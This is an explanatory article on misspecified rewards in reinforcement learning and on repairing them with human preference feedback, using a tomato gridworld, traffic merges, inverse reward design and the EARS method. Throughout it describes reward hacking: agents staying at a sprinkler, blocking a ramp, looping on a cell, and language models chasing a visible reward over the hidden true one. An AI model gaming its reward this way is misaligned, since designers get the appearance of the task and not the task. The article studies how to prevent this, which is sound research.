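# Correcting misspecified AI objectives with human feedback while retaining the designer's reward

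## How a designed reward goes wrong and how human preferences can correct it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. In many applications, a person writes the rule that computes the reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning on video games, simulated robots, traffic control and insulin dosing, and more recently on the language models behind chatbots.

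An agent's behaviour depends heavily on the reward its designer writes. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the well-known examples of optimisation going wrong. The designer can usually recognise good behaviour but cannot write a reward that captures all of it. One remedy is to keep the designer's reward and correct it with human judgements about the agent's behaviour, and another is to discard it and learn a new one from those judgements alone. The choice depends on how errors in a reward arise and how much human judgements can reveal about them.

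### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in a state, such as a robot's position and the condition of the plants around it. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to that transition. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and a segment is part of a trajectory.

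Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole trajectory and scales down the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If every run has the same known length, γ can be 1, and the return is then a plain sum of the rewards. The environment and the policy may both involve chance, so training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over the trajectories that a policy produces.

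This set-up assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The idea of a true reward, the function that would express what the designer wants, also assumes this hypothesis. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe the true reward as implicit in the behaviour the designer wants and inaccessible to both designer and agent. The designer instead writes down a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in.

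### Misspecification and its three kinds

A proxy can differ from the true reward in many places and still do no harm, provided that the behaviour which maximises it is good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, build their definition on this point. Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π. Let p be the best policy under the proxy reward and q the best policy under the true reward. The proxy is misspecified when

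J(p) < J(q).

Whether a reward is misspecified under this definition depends on the environment. A reward for speed may work perfectly on an empty road and fail on one with an on-ramp. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering of outputs under the true objective. A proxy that swaps two bad answers is misspecified by that standard, but not under the inequality above, so long as the best answer stays on top. The narrower definition usefully counts only errors that make the proxy's optimal policy worse under the true objective. But trained agents often stop short of the optimum, and an error lower in the ranking can mislead them on the way. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask a stricter question, whether any gain in proxy return could ever come with a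 loss of true return. If every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, this can happen with any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward and poorly on the true reward. Misspecification is a property of the reward itself, so a reward can be misspecified without being hacked if the agent is too weak to find the loophole.

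In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted errors in designed rewards into three kinds. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Their traffic example illustrates all three kinds of error.

Misweighting means the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Suppose the true reward combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. Optimizing a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will produce fast traffic with high emissions.

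A designer makes an ontological error by replacing one consideration with another that seems to capture the same concept. For example, a designer might measure congestion by average velocity instead of commute time because the two seem equivalent.

A reward has a scope error when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

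Five of the nine proxies led to policies with lower true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error. Pan and colleagues constructed these cases by hand, and nine are too few to rank the kinds of error by danger, but they show that a wrong reward does not always lead to bad behaviour.

Pan and colleagues also show that a proxy reward can look harmless and still lead to bad behavior. In a simulated highway merge, the true reward was based on commute time and the proxy on average velocity. Small policy networks learned to merge cars from the on-ramp with only a slight slowdown on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp. The more numerous highway cars then never had to brake, so average velocity rose, but the average commute grew much longer because the ramp cars were stuck. The behavior changed abruptly as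 network size increased, and four of the nine proxies in the study produced sudden shifts of this kind. Comparing the proxy with the true reward on sample trajectories would not have given reliable warning, since reward hacking occurred in several cases where the two were strongly and positively correlated.

### The tomato gridworld

A gridworld is a board of cells on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In one that Leike and colleagues designed, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their cells, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The visible reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. One cell puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every tomato look watered to it. Staying in that cell earns the maximum visible reward while the plants dry out.

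Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a modified version, which is the running example from here on. A run lasts 100 steps. The true reward gives the agent credit only for its first visit to each tomato, so the best policy is to visit all of them. The proxy reward also gives credit whenever the agent is at a sprinkler cell, where the tomatoes look watered even though they are not. Under the proxy, the best policy is to walk to the sprinkler and stay there, visiting only the few tomatoes on the way.

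In an invented example with ten tomatoes and no discounting, the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each first visit to a tomato and for each step at the sprinkler. An agent that visits three tomatoes in its first ten steps and spends the remaining ninety at the sprinkler has a proxy return of 93 and a true return of 3. An agent that visits all ten tomatoes and avoids the sprinkler has a return of 10 under both. The proxy is misspecified because its best policy leaves seven tomatoes unvisited. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the error is ontological, since the proxy rewards tomatoes for looking watered rather than being watered, but the rest of the designer's reward is correct.

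Language models can show a similar gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the original grids as text to four models without training them on the task. In tomato watering, GPT-5-mini collected a visible reward of 13.3 and a hidden true reward of 3.4, where the highest attainable scores are roughly 55 and 15. Not every model showed the gap, as Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The prompts did not state the goal, so part of the shortfall may reflect ignorance of the task more than exploitation of the visible reward. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in a boat-race grid. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of the roughly 45 attainable. When they then trained smaller open models on the visible reward in other grids of the suite, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened.

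Blaming the agent may seem unfair. Leike and colleagues themselves ask how an agent could know that the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler that waters every plant. The proxy reward does not distinguish the two cases, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. The designer is an obvious source, because they can look at the two runs and see which one left the tomatoes dry.

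### From comparisons to a reward function

A preference is a judgement that one trajectory is better than another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of absolute scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people wanted.

To turn comparisons into a reward function, one needs an assumption about how the reward produces the judgement. Nearly all work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the returns of two trajectories. The probability that a person prefers A is

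Pr(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

In this model, the probability that a person prefers one run to another depends only on the gap between the two returns, and it is 0.5 when the returns are equal. If one run in the tomato gridworld waters five tomatoes and another waters three, the gap in true return is 2, and the model predicts that a person will choose the five-tomato run with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. At a gap of 4, the probability is about 0.98. The model thus assumes that people sometimes choose the worse run, but do so less often as the gap grows.

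Learning runs this formula backwards. The true returns are unknown but the judgements are on record, so one takes a candidate reward function, computes the probabilities it implies, and adjusts it until the recorded judgements become likely. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For each pair, let y be 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and ½ for a tie. Then

loss = −Σ [ y log Pr(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log Pr(B ≻ A) ],

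where the sum runs over all the pairs and training makes the total as small as possible. If the candidate reward gives A a probability of 0.88 and the person did prefer A, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the person preferred B, it adds 2.13. Most of the pressure to change the reward therefore comes from pairs that the candidate ranks wrongly. Christiano and colleagues write the loss in this form, as does recent work such as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). The formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print lacks the leading minus sign. This must be a slip, because minimising the expression as printed would make the recorded judgements as unlikely as possible.

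In the sprinkler example, a person who compares the ten-tomato tour with the sprinkler run will almost certainly prefer the tour. The proxy reward scores the sprinkler run 83 higher, so that choice is nearly impossible under the model, and this one pair adds about 83 to the loss. A single comparison is therefore enough to expose the flaw but not to locate it, because the label covers a hundred steps at once and the fitting procedure has to determine which of them to re-score.

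Even unlimited comparisons cannot fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change which of two equally long runs has the higher total, so comparing such runs cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the learned reward to an average of zero.

The Bradley-Terry model is also only an approximation of how people judge, though Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful one that often works well. One known defect is that its predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap grows, whereas people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is clear. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction for a gap of 2 from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

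A deeper objection comes from 2022 work by Knox and colleagues, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite. It found that regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts human choices better than the rewards summed over a segment do. For example, one short clip from the gridworld might show the robot walking towards a dry tomato without yet reaching it, and another might show it walking away. Both earn a true reward of zero, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, but most people would pick the first. The problem is smaller when people compare complete runs, because those include the consequences.

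### Four responses to a flawed reward

When an agent hacks its reward, the designer usually edits the reward by hand and trains the agent again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this can eventually work, but they consider it slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many designers lack. Researchers have developed four methods that are more systematic.

An agent can treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer meant. It would then notice that the designer had probably never considered a sprinkler, and would avoid the cell or ask. Leike and colleagues describe an early method of this kind by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent becomes cautious wherever the stated reward is ambiguous.

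One can use human preferences to learn a correction and add it to the proxy reward. A suitable correction always exists, because it is just the difference between the true reward and the proxy. The advantage of this approach is that the correction may be far simpler than the true reward. In the tomato gridworld, for example, it is zero everywhere except at the sprinkler.

One can discard the proxy reward and fit an entire reward function to human preferences, as Christiano and colleagues did. This removes the designer's mistake about the sprinkler, but it also removes everything the designer got right about the tomatoes.

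Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and restrain the agent, usually with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, an existing policy that is often mediocre but safe. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the reference policy to define reward hacking, which occurs when optimising the proxy ends with less true reward than the reference policy earns. If the reference policy waters three tomatoes, the penalty would help to keep the agent away from the sprinkler, but it would also discourage the agent from watering the other seven.

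## Whether to keep the designer's reward or learn one from scratch

A designer who finds the agent staying at the sprinkler can use human preferences to correct the reward, or discard it and learn a new one from the preferences alone. Either way, people judge only a small part of what an agent could do. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The choice therefore depends largely on what each method assumes about the behaviour that nobody has judged.

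### Learning a reward step by step

Learning from scratch alternates between training an agent and asking people about it. Christiano and colleagues scaled the procedure up to modern neural networks in 2017. Their system starts with an untrained policy and an untrained reward function, and repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the learned function predicts.
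2. The system takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips of one to two seconds.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system drops the pair.
4. The system refits the reward function to all the comparisons so far, and the policy goes on training under the new reward.

The reward function is an ensemble, the average of several networks that each learn from a different random sample of the comparisons. The networks tend to agree where the comparisons clearly determine the answer and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues used it to select which pairs to show people, choosing from a large pool those on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made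 performance worse.

The human effort was modest. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and teaching a simulated robot took 700 comparisons, or up to an hour of work. Contractors had to keep making comparisons throughout training, because the agent could otherwise exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

The early comparisons are the least useful. An untrained policy acts at random, and two clips of a robot twitching on the floor give a person little to choose between. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. In this phase its only reward is for novelty:

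novelty reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far).

The reward is high when the agent is far from anything it has done before, so it learns varied and fairly coherent behaviour that people can then compare.

PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. Every refit changes the reward function, so the rewards stored with past transitions go out of date. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that train only on fresh experience, which need many more steps in the environment. PEBBLE instead rescores every stored transition after each refit, so the agent can keep learning from its whole history. It outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot manipulation.

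Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adapted the procedure to the tomato gridworld as a baseline for their own correction method. Their version uses five reward networks and compares complete runs instead of clips. Each round adds 361 comparisons. Some of the runs come from a reference policy that waters a few tomatoes, so the training data includes passable behaviour from the start.

### What fills in for missing judgements

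Suppose people have compared many runs in the lower half of the tomato grid and none in the upper half. The agent still needs a reward for the upper half, and the method determines where that reward comes from.

A corrected reward keeps the designer's score for unjudged transitions if the correction stays near zero wherever no comparison calls for a change. Training has to enforce this, since a network fitted to comparisons about one cell can also change its output at others. In the tomato grid, keeping the designer's score works well because the designer has already specified that tomatoes count, and the upper ones count as much as the lower ones. But a second sprinkler in the upper half would also keep its inflated score.

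The danger depends on whether the proxy overrates or underrates a behaviour. A capable agent tends to seek out overrated behaviour, which then appears in the runs that people compare, but it avoids underrated behaviour, so people may never see it. In the insulin benchmark, the proxy prioritises the cost of treatment and so penalises the policies that are best for the patient's health. An agent trained on that proxy has little incentive to demonstrate those policies.

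Behaviour that the designer's reward overrates is easier to correct, but the agent has to misbehave before people can object. This is acceptable in a simulator but may not be with a patient. Feedback also doesn't help if the agent discovers the behaviour only after labelling has ended, as a larger network might when it learns to block the ramp in the highway merge.

A reward learned from scratch relies on a neural network to generalise to behaviour that nobody has judged. This is safe when the unjudged behaviour resembles the judged behaviour in the respects that matter. For example, a network trained on the lower tomatoes may well score the upper ones correctly. But two different rewards can explain the comparisons equally well and disagree elsewhere, and nothing in the fitting procedure favours the right one. If the network learns the wrong one, training steers the agent towards behaviour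 that the network overrates. Such errors are much harder to foresee than the designer's, which a colleague has some chance of guessing because they follow from something the designer wrote.

Inverse reward design treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer meant and represents the remaining uncertainty explicitly. The agent considers many rewards that fit the evidence and can avoid situations on which they disagree. This works if the true reward is among the candidates and if holding back does no harm. It fails when all the candidates share a mistake, since their agreement is then misleading. Even when it works, caution can leave part of the task undone. For example, an agent that is unsure about the whole upper half of the grid will not water the tomatoes there.

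### What the proxy saves and what it costs

The main reason to keep a proxy reward is that it contains information people would otherwise have to supply again by choosing between pairs of runs, and each choice conveys at most one bit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an agent chooses once among n actions. The proxy ranks a bad action first and the best action second, and a reference policy takes a third action of middling quality. A single comparison between the bad action and the middling one lowers the bad action's score, which leaves the best action ranked first. Without the proxy, a learner that tries actions at random needs a number of comparisons proportional to n.

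The example works only because the proxy ranks the best action second. If the proxy ranked it near the bottom, the agent might have to try many worse actions and demote each one before reaching it, and the designer would have done better to start with no ranking.

So correcting the proxy takes fewer labels than learning from scratch only if the correction is simpler than the true reward, as it is in the tomato gridworld. If a proxy is wrong in a hundred unrelated places, the correction may be more complicated than the true reward, and people will use labels to undo mistakes that learning from scratch would have avoided. In four simulated tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their correction method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning from scratch. But these tasks favoured correction, because each proxy had a flaw that one sentence can describe.

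A proxy can also guide early exploration. An agent trained on even a flawed reward usually drives, doses insulin or waters plants from the first round, so people do not have to judge random movement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the obvious alternative by adding PEBBLE's novelty phase, in which the agent seeks varied situations, to their from-scratch learner. Its early results still trailed those of their correction method in every task except traffic. The researchers suspect that seeking variety helps little where most situations are bad. For example, many ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, and comparing harmful treatments may reveal little about a good one.

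But the proxy can also keep the agent from exploring beyond one part of the environment. In the same gridworld, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested an existing correction method that draws its comparisons from the agent's behaviour under the current corrected reward. The first agent headed for the sprinkler, passing three tomatoes on the way. The simulated judge preferred runs that reached more of these tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward around those three cells. The next agent went to the same part of the grid, leaving the tomatoes in the upper half unexplored. Further labels kept adjusting the reward in that same region, and performance did not improve. Cao and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, had obtained strong results with it on robot tasks, possibly because their proxies already led the agent towards the real goal.

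This is a serious objection to relying on the proxy for exploration, but it does not require discarding the proxy. People can also judge runs from another source, such as the reference policy, so that their feedback covers parts of the grid that the proxy-trained agent ignores.

Another advantage of a proxy is that people can read it. Before any training, a reviewer may notice that the sprinkler cell earns a point or that the reward penalises spending on insulin. A reviewer can't spot such problems by reading a network with five layers of 512 units. The correction is usually a network of similar size, so a corrected reward is only partly readable. Still, a reviewer can list the transitions where the correction is largest, and in the tomato gridworld these should be almost only transitions involving the sprinkler.

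The best argument for learning a reward from scratch is that correcting the designer's reward can leave the designer's blind spots in place. Someone who forgot the sprinkler when writing the reward may forget it again when choosing which runs to check, and the corrected reward keeps the error in situations nobody checks. Learning from scratch removes the error, but without feedback on the sprinkler, its score is whatever the network happens to produce. Discarding the designer's reward helps most when the people comparing runs know something the designer did not and see behaviour varied enough for their comparisons to reflect it.

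### How learned rewards fail

In the tomato gridworld, the from-scratch learner failed even though its reward did not include the sprinkler. After 1,800 comparisons, or about five rounds, it had seen many pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was preferred. It inferred a reward for every entry into a tomato cell, not only the first, so the resulting agent went to a single tomato cell and stayed there.

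In the invented ten-tomato example, suppose the learned reward is 1 for each step on a tomato cell. An agent that arrives at step 5 and stays until step 100 gets a learned return of 96 and a true return of 1, which is less than the sprinkler run earned.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the labels from the true reward, so labeling errors did not cause the drop in performance. Presumably few of the compared runs contained loops, so rewarding every visit and rewarding only first visits explained the comparisons about equally well. Once the agent loops, the next comparisons can count against looping. Performance did recover in later rounds, but then it fell again and kept oscillating. Outside an experiment, a designer can't observe the true reward and would struggle to know when to stop.

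Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the loop as a means mistaken for an end, because entering a tomato cell matters only as a way to water every tomato. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this error in an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0. At each step, an agent that tries to leave it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

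The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97. Suppose the reward function is right except that it gives the intermediate state M/20, or 5, for being on the way to the goal. The agent then earns 5 per step by staying there, but an average of about 1.03 by moving on, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting in the common state. It therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

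Human preferences can produce this error even with unlimited data. People judge a short clip partly by where it leads, as with the robot walking towards a dry tomato. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to the rewards within the clip. A state's value is the future reward an agent can expect from there if it acts optimally, relative to the long-run average. The usual fitting procedure attributes the entire judgement to rewards within the clip, so it counts expected future reward as reward already received.

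When people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward provably equals the value function plus a constant. In the numerical example, the learned reward is about 99 higher at the goal than at the common state, and about 97 higher at the intermediate state, so the agent earns almost as much for being near the goal as for reaching it. Comparing longer clips produces a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

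The theorem applies only to this small example, but similar behaviour has appeared in a video game. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward fitted to human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the error severe: the agent cannot return to the goal often, and it can easily remain at, or return to, an intermediate step that is valuable but earns little true reward.

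The tomato loop looks the same but has a different cause. The simulated judge there counted only true reward over complete runs, so its judgements could not have confused future reward with present reward. More varied comparisons should fix the tomato learner's problem, but not that of a learner whose model of human judgement is wrong. That learner needs either a better model of human judgement or comparisons of complete runs.

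Hand-written rewards have the same flaw, which weakens the case for keeping a proxy. Designers often reward progress because it speeds up learning. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle closer to a goal and learned to ride in circles around the goal. But a reviewer can see the progress term in a hand-written reward and remove it, or rewrite it using a method Ng and colleagues published in 1999, which rewards progress without changing the ranking of policies. A learned reward has no separate progress term to remove. The incentive to make progress is not always harmful, though. Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on the real reward, and suggested that the feedback gave a better-shaped signal.

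A learned reward can also pick up features that merely accompany good behaviour. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a theoretical example in which a language model has three possible answers. The learned reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Initial probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
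|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The initial model gives answer C only 2% of the time, and the learned reward ranks the two common answers, A and B, correctly. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Average acceptability starts at 0.743 and rises to about 0.82 with λ = 0.1, because training mostly moves probability from B to A. It drops to about 0.55 with λ = 0.005 and falls to 0.4 as λ approaches zero, because the model then gives answer C almost every time.

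Moderate training on this learned reward helps but strong training hurts, so a successful early test does not show that further optimisation is safe. The same is true of a designer's flawed proxy, but nobody wrote the spurious feature into the learned reward, so nobody knows to look for it. A learned correction to the designer's reward can also introduce such features.

### Discarding the reward but keeping designed features

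A designer can also discard the reward's formula but keep the features it was built from. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents one such method, EARS, which uses preferences to set the weights of a few readable features without running the agent.

EARS begins with a structured conversation between two instances of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and of the data available at each step. They discuss what people might care about, drop any concerns the data cannot measure, and write each remaining one as a feature, which is a small Python function. For pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the severity of the restrictions and the hospital capacity. The model also estimates the possible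 range of each feature's total over a full run.

The judge then compares imagined trajectories. Each consists only of a total for each feature, drawn at random from the estimated range, with no states or actions. For example, a judge might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The two options differ in at most two features, which should make the trade-off easier to consider. The method uses an uncertainty measure to choose which pair to ask about.

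The reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ. The return of an undiscounted run is therefore w·Φ, where Φ contains the feature totals, so weights learned from totals also work for single steps. In the tomato gridworld, if the features were the number of first visits and the number of steps at the sprinkler, human feedback would need to determine only two weights.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two target rewards for each. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the target's, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With 2,000 simulated, noisy preferences, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin targets. When they replaced the designed features with the environment's raw variables, the insulin scores fell to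 0.44 and 0.07, so its accuracy there depended heavily on the designed features.

They also tried asking a language model to write the whole reward function. For comparison, they gave EARS the same written description of the objective and let a language model judge the imagined pairs. The most detailed descriptions, which another model wrote after reading the target reward's code, gave these scores:

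| Target reward | Model writes the reward | EARS with a model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, including the political cost of restrictions | at most 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without the political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, patient's health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly financial cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

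On the insulin health target, a model scored 0.16 with no description of the objective, hardly different from the 0.21 it scored with the detailed one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a very detailed description often produces no better a reward than no description. In the table, direct prompting did best on average speed and the financial cost of insulin, the flawed proxies in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, and did poorly on the richer targets. Using the model as a judge helped greatly with insulin but hardly at all with the richer traffic target. With a less detailed description of that target, like one a careful person might write, EARS did worse than direct prompting.

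These scores measure agreement on a fixed set of trajectories, all from agents being trained on the target reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train an agent on an EARS reward, so the tests could not show whether an agent would find a loophole in it. The simulated preferences also had an advantage, because they came from a substitute judge fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories. The experiment used this judge because the true reward cannot score an imagined trajectory. No human judged imagined trajectories, many of which may be physically impossible.

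For behaviour that nobody has judged, EARS relies on its features and assumes that their effects add up. This is a good way to correct wrong weights, but it cannot correct a bad feature. If the list contains "tomatoes that look watered" but no feature that distinguishes the sprinkler, no set of weights will express what the designer wants, however many comparisons people make.

### Questions to answer before choosing

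The choice depends partly on whether someone can say what is wrong with the proxy. If one sentence describes the flaw and the rest of the reward is sound, little has to be learned to correct it. If only the proportions are in doubt, it may be enough to keep the features and learn their weights. If nobody trusts any of the terms, the reward is a poor starting point, and learning one from scratch loses little.

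Training on the proxy in a simulator will often show whether its error attracts the agent or repels it. If the agent rushes to the sprinkler, for example, people can see that the proxy overrates going there. If the proxy makes good behaviour look bad, the agent will tend to avoid that behaviour, so people need examples of it from elsewhere, such as a reference policy or a human expert.

Whether the designer's reward is corrected or a new one is learned from scratch, the agent acts and people then judge the result. Both approaches therefore need a setting where bad behaviour is tolerable while the agent learns. Without such a setting, comparisons of imagined behaviour or a deliberately cautious agent may be the only options.

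The feedback depends partly on what the judges see. Two-second clips are quick to compare but encourage people to reward promising positions. Complete runs avoid much of that problem, but they take longer to watch and make it harder to tell which step was at fault. The viewpoint also matters. If an agent wears a bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered, a person watching through the agent's camera will also see watered tomatoes.

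If people stop judging behaviour when training ends, the reward's values for any behaviour they haven't judged become permanent. This matters especially if the designer plans to train new agents on the same reward, since learned rewards have sometimes failed when researchers reused them this way.

Gans proves that a language model trained hard on one weighting of several criteria can do worse under another weighting than a system that keeps a range of answers and selects among them afterwards. A designer who expects priorities to change has a reason to keep the reward's terms separate and readable, so that they can change a weight and retrain without collecting new comparisons.

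## Inferring the intended reward from the one the designer wrote

Correcting a reward and learning one from scratch both depend on people judging an agent's behaviour. The written reward is also a kind of human feedback, because designers usually adjust it until the agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way carries much more information about the environments in which the designer tried it than about any others.

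*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a method. In its main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. The engineer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but after deployment the robot encounters lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps. The engineer may have wanted such a penalty, so the robot has a reason to avoid the lava.

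### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto had earlier described the designer's task as the reward design problem. It has four parts: the true reward, a training environment, the set of rewards the designer could write, and a model that predicts how the agent would behave under each of those rewards. The designer must pick the reward whose resulting behaviour earns the most true reward in the training environment. Singh and colleagues focused on agents with limited abilities, which can do better with a reward that differs from the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer's abilities are limited.

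The inverse problem starts from the proxy that the designer chose and asks which true reward would explain the choice. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. Let v be the weights of the proxy and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals of the behaviour that v produces in the training environment, so that w·φ(v) is the true return of that behaviour if w is right. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w writes v with probability

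P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The probability of a proxy thus rises exponentially with the true return it leads to in training. The constant β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best available proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1:

Z(w) = the sum of exp(β w·φ(u)) over every proxy u that the designer could have written.

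Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after seeing the proxy:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before anyone wrote a reward. Dividing by Z(w) matters because a candidate that assigned high reward to everything would otherwise look like an excellent explanation of any proxy.

Z(w) is also hard to compute, because it sums over every possible proxy and each term requires solving a planning problem to find how an agent would behave under that proxy. The sum has to be repeated for each candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations.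 In effect, the robot computes what the proxy would make it do in training and treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

In the lava example, no training map contains lava, so the lava entry of φ(u) is zero for every proxy u. The lava weight in w is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the designer's choice of proxy gives information about the dirt and grass weights but leaves the posterior for the lava weight equal to its prior.

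### Planning for the worst plausible reward

This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot maximises the expected reward. On an invented map, each dirt cell has a reward of −1. A short route crosses five dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses ten dirt cells. Four samples from the posterior give lava a weight of −8, −3, 2 and 9. Their average is 0, so the short route has an expected return of −5 against −10 for the detour, and the robot drives through the lava. Under the least favourable sample, −8, the short route has a return of −13, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

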